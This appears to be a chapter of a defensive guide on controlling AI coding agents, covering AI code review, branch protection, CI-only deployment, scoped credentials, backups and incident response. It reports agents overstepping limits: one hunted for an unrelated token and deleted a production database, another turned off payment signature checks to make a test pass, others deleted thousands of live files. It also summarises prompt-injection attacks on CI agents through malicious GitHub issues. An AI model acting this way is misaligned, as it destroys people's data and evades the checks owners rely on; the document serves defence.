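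Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, got much better results. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. The review agent could explore the repository but wasn't told whether the pull request contained a bug. A bug counted as caught if it was among the agent's five most serious findings. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

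Developers had discovered about half of these bugs only after the merge, and Opus 5 caught 64.2% of those. This is good evidence that a model can find faults that human reviewers miss. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, so reviewers also find some faults that the model misses. The test doesn't count false alarms or bugs that nobody has found yet.

Results dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. The agents also did worse on large pull requests that mixed different kinds of change, and misleading descriptions or code comments sometimes led them to wrong conclusions.

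In *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, Pogorelec (2026) reports GitHub's own figures on how more effort improves reviews. At each effort level, Copilot sends the change to several AI reviewers independently and combines their findings.

| Level | AI reviewers | How Copilot filters findings | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
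| Lite | 4 | Enough reviewers must report the same issue | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks them | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, across three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

The Max review level costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more of the issues. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, but Max only on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, so the levels weren't all tested on the same code. Even Max misses about a third of the issues, but $7.90 is still cheap for a Max review of a change to payment code.

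Since September 2026, Copilot's review can also count as one of a repository's required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says this is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Copilot can also review changes written by GitHub's own agent, but GitHub still requires a person to review and merge them. A team could reasonably let Copilot approve changes to its documentation, but not to payment code, settings or workflows, given how many issues its reviews miss.

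### Shared blind spots

If one model writes a bug because it misunderstands the task, a second model may misunderstand the task in the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this as a problem of correlated errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. Together they will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they always miss the same bugs. Models from one family share much of their training, so they should be closer to the second case. Without a separate statement of what the code is for, the reviewer also can only check the code against itself.

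GitHub's tests suggest that the problem extends to models from different companies. With a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2%. Two statistically independent reviewers that each caught 61.3% would together catch about 85%. The comparison is rough because the two models had to share the budget and some bugs are hard for any reviewer, but a second company's model is plainly not an independent reviewer.

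A second review by the same model can also find new bugs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate reviews by the same model overlapped in only about half of their findings.

Models differ widely in how well they review their own work, so a team can't assume that self-review that works for one agent will work for another. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked ten models to modernise old code and then judge whether it still behaved as before. The models approved 83 of their 262 errors, or 32%. Five approved almost none of their errors, while the other five approved between 20% and all of them. Models that made fewer errors weren't better at spotting them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review helped Codex with GPT-5.5 but did little for Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing.

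*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. It bases this partly on how quickly agents have improved at repairing real software, from under 2% of the tasks in one well-known benchmark to more than 70% by late 2025. The improvement is real, and the rise in bug detection from 47.7% to 71.9% is further evidence of it. But fixing a known bug is a different task from noticing an unknown one. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team and lets someone object that the team doesn't want the change at all.

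In a controlled study that Yang, He and colleagues cite, expert developers who were given AI-written reviews while reviewing code found more minor problems, because the AI's comments drew their attention to them. They found no additional serious problems and saved no time. A colleague reviewing the payment change should probably read the diff before the AI's comments.

### More changes than people can read

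An agent can create a lot of work for reviewers while taking little of a developer's time. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If five people on a team did the same, they would have 15 to review before writing anything new. At half an hour each, the reviews would take seven and a half hours.

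Each change an agent writes can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. Much of this effort falls on people who didn't ask for the change. In open source, they may be volunteers who have never met the person running the agent.

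One response is to automate more of the reviewing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that have adopted coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues recommend matching both human and automated effort to the complexity of the change, and Copilot now has a setting that does this for its own reviews. This approach saves time on routine work, but a change that looks routine can still contain a dangerous line.

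To reduce the load on reviewers, teams can also limit how many agent pull requests one developer may have open, require the requester to read each one before a colleague does, and send back any that mix unrelated changes. These rules slow the agents down, which some teams will resent. But finishing a change sooner doesn't help if it then waits a week for a reviewer, or if the reviewer approves it without reading it.

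### A small payment change and a large one

The pull request described earlier changes one line of payment code and adds one test. A colleague can check the rounding rule, work out an example by hand and confirm that the test fails on the old code. That takes perhaps ten minutes, and the colleague will then understand the whole change.

Now suppose the agent had gone further. It ran a formatting tool over the whole project, updated several libraries, moved the payment functions to a new folder and fixed the rounding. The pull request has 41 files and 2,300 changed lines, with the title "Tidy payments and fix failing test". More than halfway down, in a settings file, is this edit:

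```diff
- verify_payment_messages: true
+ verify_payment_messages: false
```

The payment company sends the shop a signed message each time a customer pays, and this setting makes the shop check the signature. The agent's test messages had no valid signature, so the agent turned off the check for the whole shop. After the merge, anyone who found out where to send these messages could fake a payment and receive goods for free.

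All the tests pass. The secret detection that GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) added in November wouldn't flag the edit, because the word "false" isn't a secret. An AI reviewer might spot it, but such reviewers do worse on large mixed changes, and the title doesn't mention it. A colleague who has been scrolling through reformatted lines for 20 minutes could easily miss it too.

The colleague should start with the list of changed files and open the settings, workflows, library versions and tests before the rest. They would find the edit within a few minutes this way, but they can reject the pull request without finding it. The developer asked for one test to be fixed, so 41 changed files are reason enough to ask for the rounding fix on its own.

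## Keeping unreviewed changes out of production

An agent's pull request can't harm customers until someone merges it, which gives a colleague time to find any dangerous code. But an agent can also change production without opening a pull request, which leaves the colleague nothing to review before the change takes effect.

### Three routes to production

A change can reach production through a merge that deploys automatically, through a direct push or deploy command that skips the pull request, or through a credential that works on live systems.

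At many companies, when someone merges a pull request into the main branch, CI automatically builds and tests the result, then deploys it to the live servers.

An agent can skip the pull request in two ways. If the main branch accepts direct pushes, the agent can push its commits there, which starts the same automatic deployment. It can also run a deploy command, which sends the code in the laptop's folder directly to the servers. Hosting companies offer these commands so that one person can publish a small site in a minute. After such a deployment, the live code may not match any version on GitHub.

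An agent with a production credential can change production without changing any code. The password from the settings file lets it alter the shop's orders, the saved cloud login lets it delete the database server, and the SSH key lets it log in to a server and edit its settings.

Code review only covers changes that are waiting to be merged. A direct push publishes changes before a colleague has read them, and a command run on a live database produces no diff to review. The agent that emptied a developer's live database in July 2026 used such a command, so even a strict review policy wouldn't have stopped it.

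According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), the hosting company Vercel said in June that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. That count includes previews, which are trial versions of a site, so the agents' share of changes to live sites may be much lower. Paddo also cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3%.

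Changes outside code review can do serious damage even when no agent is involved. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, made a query return duplicate rows. The duplicates made a file too big for the program that read it, and the program crashed, causing an outage of nearly six hours. The program already had a bug, as paddo points out, but the permissions change triggered it, and nobody would have made that change through a pull request.

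### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. It hosted its database with Railway. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted that database. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence the next day:

1. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes.
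2. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
3. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
5. It sent one request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
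6. The volume belonged to production. Its backups went too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the newest recoverable backup, which was three months old, and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

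Crane alerted Railway on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered. Most of the harm to customers came from the wait for recovery. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane.

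*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains how lost backups could be recovered. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, in addition to the backups that customers set up. The API request had also deleted the database's backup records, which made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

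The agent's reason for deleting the volume is less certain. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation, which may not be the real cause. The request to Railway is on record, though, and it fits two of Anthropic's four causes: overreach, because the agent searched for a token and deleted a volume, and a mistake, because it took a production volume for a staging one.

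Careful code review apparently didn't stop an agent from wiping a production database. The unofficial summary in Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* describes a senior developer who read every line, had unit tests throughout and sent pull requests only to the development branch. Even if that account is exaggerated, none of these checks applies to an API request.

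### Which credential the agent used

Published accounts describe the token differently. Crane says he created it to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of PocketOS's services) through Railway's command-line tool. Clauday calls it an old command-line key, and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a root API token, a term that suggests a master key.

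These descriptions all refer to one credential, a long-lived Railway API token with account scope, stored in a file on the user's machine. Abdelwahab confirms its lifetime, scope and location. Railway issued the token, so Railway is the best authority on what it could do, while Crane is the best authority on why it existed. "Root" describes its power fairly, since account scope covers everything in the account across all its workspaces, but Abdelwahab doesn't list a separate root token.

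Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited further to a single environment. He also admits that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

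A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed to manage the domains of live services, and none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action. A token that could change production's domains could presumably also have deleted its database. Crane was wrong that tokens had no limits, but he was right that he couldn't limit one to managing domains, which was the limit he needed most.

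### Two readings of who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules for the project, but the agent acted anyway. Crane was also paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so a cheap model wasn't the explanation. He considers Railway's failures worse because they were part of its design: a token with far more access than it needed, a deletion that required no confirmation, and backups stored with the data they backed up.

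Many people online blamed Crane. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), quotes a typical verdict. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions and used an old part of the API. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, sungkhum asked what Railway would change. One person replied that customers should be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file, though the thread also included requests for narrower keys. In the view of Crane's critics, a company that stores an account-wide token where an agent can read it, and has no recent backup of its own, has caused most of its own trouble.

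Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no reply from either.

Railway's later changes support part of Crane's case. Its website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway has now given its API the same delay. Railway had an earlier warning on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case, when a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation noted, but this was a dangerous default even though it was documented.

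Crane's critics are right about the token and the backups. The token was on a machine he controlled, and Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The safety rules he relied on were also weaker than he thought. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive Git commands, and deleting a volume isn't one. Crane rightly concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it can reach have to enforce the limits. Although customers can't redesign Railway's API, they can remove the token from the machine.

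### Protected branches that the agent can't override

A protected branch is a repository branch that nobody can change until set conditions are met. For the shop's main branch, the team could require a pull request, approval from someone other than the person who asked for the change, and a passing run of the payment tests. GitHub then rejects direct pushes from people and agents alike.

Whether branch rules can stop an agent depends on whose login it uses. GitHub's standard branch rules don't apply to administrators unless the team chooses to include them. In a small company the developer is often an administrator, so an agent with the developer's saved login could bypass the rules or turn them off.

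The agent should have its own GitHub account or app, with permission to push to its own branches but not to change the repository's rules. The team should also apply the rules to administrators, because otherwise an agent that finds an administrator's login on the developer's laptop can bypass them. When the rules cover administrators, they can change production code without review only by first changing the rules, which is hard to do by accident and leaves an entry in GitHub's log.

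Branch protection does nothing about a deploy command, because the command doesn't go through GitHub.

### Deployment only from CI

The company can block deployments from the developer's laptop by configuring its servers to accept new code only from CI and configuring CI to deploy only from the protected branch. The developer's cloud login then lacks permission to deploy, so an agent using that login can't deploy either.

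CI also needs a credential for production. A team can store a permanent one as a secret, but a safer arrangement gives CI a new credential for each job:

1. A deployment job starts after a merge to the main branch.
2. GitHub gives the job a signed statement that names the repository and the branch.
3. The cloud provider checks the signature and compares the names with a rule that the team has written.
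4. If they match, the provider issues a credential that can deploy this one program and expires within, say, an hour.
5. The job deploys the code, and the credential soon becomes useless.

An agent on the laptop can't ask for this credential because it can't produce the signed statement. It would have to get its code merged first.

These rules make CI a valuable target for attackers, because any code that runs in the deployment job can use the credential, including a malicious library or an edited workflow file. The deployment job should therefore only install a finished program, while a separate job with no credentials downloads the libraries and runs the tests.

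### The Black Hat attacks on CI

Research from August 2026 examines a difficult case for this arrangement. Many projects run a coding agent inside CI to sort new GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue in a public repository, so the agent reads text from strangers on a machine that may hold secrets.

Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on coding agents at Black Hat USA. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that one malicious issue could be enough to run an attacker's code and steal credentials. The flaws affected agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running with default settings in the companies' own repositories. An attacker with these credentials might also alter the software that the company publishes, which would affect everyone who installs it.

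Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, attributes the shared flaw to how the software hands over trust. One stage treats something as safe, and a later stage relies on that decision while giving the same thing more authority. For example, a workflow might let an agent read an issue because reading seems harmless, then run the agent's output on a machine that holds secrets.

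All three companies released mitigations. In April, for example, Google changed how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder when nobody is there to answer a question, and tightened the agent's list of permitted tools. Its notice, in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), warned that the change could affect existing CI workflows. Teams with similar agents therefore have to update the software and check their own settings.

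Deployment only from CI doesn't survive this test if every workflow can reach the deployment credential. An outsider who couldn't push a single line to the main branch might then be able to deploy by writing a bug report. The control still works if the team separates the jobs:

- The workflow that reads issues has no secrets, and it can read the code but not change it.
- Only the deployment job can get the production credential, and only for code on the protected branch.
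- A named person approves the job before it gets the credential.
- Nobody can change a workflow file without a review.

An attacker whose injection succeeded would then control an agent that can do little except read public code. The shop's repository is probably private, so strangers can't file issues, but a colleague could still paste a customer's complaint containing an injection into an issue.

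### Short-lived credentials and a laptop without production keys

The token in the PocketOS case was still valid after the task it was created for had ended. If it had expired after an hour, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

Railway now offers agents a connection that works this way. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and Railway issues short-lived tokens without saving any to disk. The agent also gets a fixed set of tools instead of the whole API. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an agent with even a five-minute token could do the same damage if the token permits deletion. Short lifetimes protect against old tokens left behind, but the agent's current token still needs narrow permissions.

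For the payment test, a good credential would expire after one hour, work only on the test database, and not allow the agent to create more credentials.

To get production keys off the laptop, the developer should search the disk and also check the list of active tokens at each company the shop uses, revoking any whose purpose nobody can name. The search alone isn't enough because a developer may not know what a key can do, as Crane didn't with the domain token. Revoking a token makes every copy useless, including copies in old backups and chat transcripts. The shop's developer would also change the production password, replace the SSH key with one that production servers don't accept, and log out of the cloud command-line tool.

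Someone still has to be able to repair production when it breaks at night, so a team can keep an emergency login on a device where no agent runs and have the system alert a colleague whenever anyone uses it. This adds a few minutes to an emergency repair. A one-person business may find it excessive, but such a business is also the least likely to have anyone else who can undo a deletion.

### A delay or a second person for deletions

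Some credential will eventually be in the wrong place, so the service that holds the data should delay deletion. Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, and the customer can cancel during that time. In the PocketOS case, Crane knew about the loss within minutes, so with such a delay he could have undone it himself.

Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't work, because an agent that can send the deletion request can usually look up the name and include it. A text message is better if the agent can't read the developer's messages. The safest approval comes from a second person, who would question a request to delete the production database to fix a test.

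The delay has to cover every way of deleting. Railway had built a careful process for deletions on its website, but the agent unintentionally bypassed it by using the API.

The 48-hour delay also covers only actions that the hosting company can see. docrocket-mad, who posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had run a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. To Railway, this looked like ordinary use of a volume that still existed. One forum reply said the case lacked the safeguards of the PocketOS one, and another said Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. An agent with the production password could delete the shop's orders with the same command, and the delay would not apply.

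### Staged release

A bad change can still pass review and reach production through CI. In a staged release, the company first gives the new version to a few users and watches for problems. Amazon starts with one machine, moves to one small region and takes most of a week to release everywhere, according to paddo. Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, waiting six hours at each step, so a full release takes a day.

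Automatic checks can reverse a release if something goes wrong. Stripe, a payment company, deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100, about 18%. Stripe didn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, so the number of bad changes the checks caught is unknown.

The checks catch only problems that affect what they measure. If the agent's change crashed the shop's checkout, failed payments would rise at the 5% stage and the release would stop, but a change that overcharged customers by a penny would probably pass every stage because payments would still go through normally. Anthropic had a similar problem in early 2026. Its tests showed no problem with an instruction telling Claude Code to be less verbose, but users complained for weeks before Anthropic traced part of the decline in quality to it. Anthropic then promised gradual releases and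 longer trial periods for such changes.

Some changes can't be undone at any stage. The shop can't take back an email or a payment, and switching back to the old code doesn't help if that code needs a database column that the new version removed. For databases, paddo recommends adding the new structure first and keeping the old one working until the team is sure. An agent that has just fixed a test may treat the unused column as clutter, so the team has to tell it to leave the column alone.

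### Backups under separate control

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup. Crane complained that one request could remove both the data and Railway's volume backups of it. The shop could send its backups to a different account, ideally with a different company. The production system would be allowed to add new copies there but not to change or delete old ones, and neither the developer's everyday login nor any credential on the laptop would work on that account.

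Railway's disaster backups met that condition, which is why PocketOS got its data back. But Crane didn't know they could help and couldn't restore the data from them himself, so customers shouldn't count on backups that only the hosting company can find.

Separate backups also limit the loss when the other controls miss its cause, as with the deleted tables reported on Railway's forum. They don't include data added after the last copy, so if the shop makes one every night, a deletion at 6 p.m. still loses a day of orders.

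### Outages after AI-assisted changes

Amazon has had the best documented outages of this kind at a large company, and it disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, a tool customers use to track their cloud costs was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

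Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and the same could happen with any tool. In an earlier Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

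The two accounts are compatible. If an agent with too much authority deletes an environment, its permissions explain how it could do so, but not why it did. Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that it sees unreviewed access as the danger. The review rule requires a second person even for changes that involve no pull request.

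Amazon's shopping site had several outages in March 2026, one of which lasted nearly six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in recent incidents. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off such changes. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Amazon denies requiring this. The note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, so it isn't clear that the rule ever took effect.

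Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon updated its guidance for staff and acknowledged that its systems had let one engineering team's error spread too far. Reviewing AI-written code would not have caught this error, because a person made the change. Limits on how far one change can spread would have reduced the damage, regardless of who or what made the change.

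Surveys suggest that production incidents linked to AI-generated code are common, but they are weak evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of these leaders, 81% said that their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it. In a survey by the monitoring company New Relic, 78% of 200 leaders reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code. Large companies have many incidents and now use AI in much of their work, so most could probably link at least one incident to AI. Neither survey measures the risk of a single AI-generated change or compares it with the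 risk of a change written by hand.

People can also be too quick to blame AI. In November 2026, seven large organisations, including Microsoft and the American aviation regulator, had outages within five days. Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. The cause was a bug in a July update that appeared only under a certain kind of load, more than three months after release, so even a week-long staged release could have missed it.

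### The three routes on the payment laptop

The table shows what the agent could do on the laptop before the developer restricted it, assuming merges to the shop's main branch deploy automatically.

| Route | How the payment request could reach production | Control that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A merge that deploys automatically | Someone merges the 41-file pull request, and CI deploys the shop with its payment check turned off | A protected branch that requires a colleague's approval; a staged release limits the harm if the colleague misses the line |
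| A direct push or deploy command | The agent pushes the same changes to the main branch with the developer's login, or sends the laptop's copy of the shop to the live servers through the cloud command-line tool | For the push, a protected branch whose rules also bind administrators, and a separate GitHub identity for the agent; for the deploy command, servers that accept code only from CI's deployment job |
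| A credential that changes live systems | The agent adds a column to the production database with the password from the settings file, or deletes the database server with the cloud login | No production credentials on the laptop; if one remains, a delay or second person for deleting the server, and backups that the credential can't delete |

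## Noticing a bad session and repairing the damage

Some sessions will go wrong despite these controls, and the developer will have to work out what the agent did before undoing it. How well they can do that depends mostly on what they recorded beforehand.

### What to record

Suppose the agent on the unrestricted payment laptop connects to the production database while the developer is on the train. The laptop's system logs might show that Python started, a file changed and the laptop contacted a remote address. The logs would look the same whether a test's set-up code fell back to the production address, the agent decided to try a migration there, or the agent followed instructions planted in a library's documentation.

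OpenAI found the same limitation with its own staff's computers. Ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, and the security team still has to work out why Codex did it and what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export its own events too, using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs between programs. For the payment test, a useful record would contain the following:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
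|---|---|---|
| The user's request, word for word | "The payment test is failing, please fix it." | What the developer authorised |
| Each tool call, with the time, folder and host | `pytest tests/test_payment.py`, 14:02, home laptop | What the agent tried to do |
| Each approval decision, and who or what made it | Allowed by a standing rule | Which safeguard needs fixing |
| Connections that the proxy allowed or refused | Refused: production database | Whether data could have left the laptop |
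| The result | One test failed, with a connection error | Whether the action took effect |

The remedy for a harmful command depends on how it was approved. If a standing rule allowed it, the developer should delete that rule. Deleting rules won't help if the developer approved the command from their phone without reading it.

A log of tool calls shows that the agent ran `pytest`, but not every file that the test code opened, so the developer also needs the system logs. OpenAI uses both. When security software reports that Codex did something unusual on a laptop, an AI agent checks the Codex log for the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any blocked connections. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real incident.

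A full log is also better evidence than the agent's own explanation because it contains the text the model received before it acted, including any planted instructions.

### When to write the log, and where to keep it

Brightwave's host broker logs each change before making it, and refuses the request if it can't save the record. If it crashes halfway through, the log shows the intended change without an outcome, so the developer knows which file to check. A program that logs changes only after making them could crash in between and leave an unrecorded change.

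The developer should send a copy of the log to another machine that the agent can't write to, because an agent that wipes the home folder may delete the log too.

Logs also collect private material. Brightwave leaves out file contents and full file paths, because even a list of the private files someone has used can be sensitive. On the payment laptop, a log like this would show that the agent had read the settings file, but it wouldn't contain another copy of the password. The developer would know to change the password, but the log wouldn't help them find an instruction planted in a README.

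A full transcript would contain the instruction, but also the password. If the developer uses Remote Control, Anthropic keeps such a transcript on its servers. Organisations can't turn on Remote Control if they have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data, or if they use Anthropic's set-up for American health-privacy rules.

### The deletion of 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. The post was already gone when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it on 25 September, so the available evidence is press accounts of one person's story. The fullest account, Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the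 loss. It includes no reply from Anthropic.

The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The two accounts give this sequence:

1. The developer asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project for testing.
2. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy.
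3. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk.
4. The script treated the junctions as folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.
5. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something.

The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the old mirror. The script also damaged the `.git` folder, which held the project's local history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server.

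At that speed, the script was deleting about 468 live files a second. If a developer watching from a phone had needed 20 seconds to notice, open the session and press stop, they would have lost more than 9,000 files. They would probably have taken longer, because the agent had a reason to delete a folder, so seeing it delete one wouldn't have looked wrong. The model couldn't have reacted in time either if it received the command's output only when the command finished, as is usual.

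Even an agent that detects a deletion in progress may fail to stop it. The CyberSec Guru, a security news site, describes a case in which Claude Code ran a deletion script in the background, detected that files were disappearing and tried to kill the process, but the script ran for four minutes.

A check before the script started would have had a better chance. For example, the agent could have run a version that only listed the files the script would delete. The list would have been more than seven times as long as it should have been, with most of the files coming from the live project.

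Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. But a sandbox that let the agent write anywhere in the live project would still have allowed these deletions. For this task, the developer could have made the live project read-only and let the agent write only to the mirror.

Users have reported similar losses with Codex. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project and it began deleting their whole C: drive. They noticed only when errors appeared for files it didn't have permission to delete, and they estimate that they lost 700 GB. Another user in the thread reports losing about 240 GB after redirecting their Downloads and Documents folders to a second drive. Redirected folders can cause the same errors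 in a script as junctions. Neither report has independent confirmation.

### Warning signs

Most problems develop more slowly than a deletion script, which gives the developer time to act on signs in the log. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for credentials, for example in environment variables or the SSH folder | The test needs a key that the developer forgot to supply | Pause the session and check whether a credential appeared in the output |
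| The sandbox or reviewer model refuses several requests in a row | The limits are too tight for the task | Read the refused commands together, and stop the session if they are different ways of doing the same forbidden thing |
| Files change outside the project, or "permission denied" errors appear for unrelated folders | A tool is writing to its cache | Stop the process at once and investigate afterwards |
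| The laptop contacts a new remote address | A library has moved to another download site | Block the address and find out what the laptop sent |
| The agent edits its own settings, command rules or instruction files | The developer asked for the change | Stop the session and restore the settings from a known good copy |
| Claude Code displays a notice that another connection has taken over the session | The developer opened it somewhere else | If they didn't, end the session and check the account's devices |

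The developer can't rely on the diff for most of these. Claude Code shows a diff on the phone, but only for the Git repository, so it wouldn't reveal a deleted photo folder or a stolen key.

False alarms are common. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. The figures cover AI use across whole companies, so the proportion for coding agents may differ.

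Because so many alerts are false alarms, the first response should usually be quick and easy to reverse, such as pausing the session, which delays work by a few minutes. A developer who replaced every key after every alert would soon start ignoring the alerts. Deletions outside the project are an exception, because thousands of files could be lost while the developer waits for more evidence.

### The order of repair

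If the signs point to real damage, the developer should generally work in this order:

1. Stop the worker or agent program, along with any scripts it has started. Disconnecting the phone isn't enough, because Claude Code's session on the laptop keeps running after Remote Control disconnects. If the developer is on the train and the session doesn't respond, they may have to ask someone at home to switch the laptop off.
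2. Disconnect the laptop from the network. A Cursor worker then can't receive more tool calls, and a malicious program can't upload more data. Copy the logs and the transcript to another disk before repairing anything.
3. From a different computer, change the vendor account's password if someone may have stolen it, and then revoke its devices and tokens. Anthropic's account page lists the devices enrolled in Trusted Devices, and removing one cancels its credential immediately. The device can enrol again after a fresh sign-in, which is why the password comes first. In a company, an administrator can use "Sign out everywhere" to cancel all of a member's sessions and enrolled devices.
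4. Replace the exposed credentials, starting with those that work on production. Cancel the old ones as well, since creating a new key doesn't disable the stolen one. Then look through each service's own log for anything that someone did with the old key.
5. Inspect every branch, commit and pull request that the agent or the developer's account has pushed since the session began. Look for edits to workflow files, and check whether CI ran the code. Warn colleagues who may have downloaded it.
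6. Restore files and data from copies made before the session.

If a working password has already left the laptop, a colleague should start replacing it while the developer stops the agent. An attacker could use the password within minutes, even if the laptop is offline.

The cause determines which credentials count as exposed. If the agent made a mistake and the log shows it opened only the settings file, the company needs to replace the production password. If malicious code ran, the log of tool calls won't include everything the code read, so the developer should assume the code took every credential it could reach. There would be few of these on the restricted laptop, but on the unrestricted one they would include the SSH key and the cloud login.

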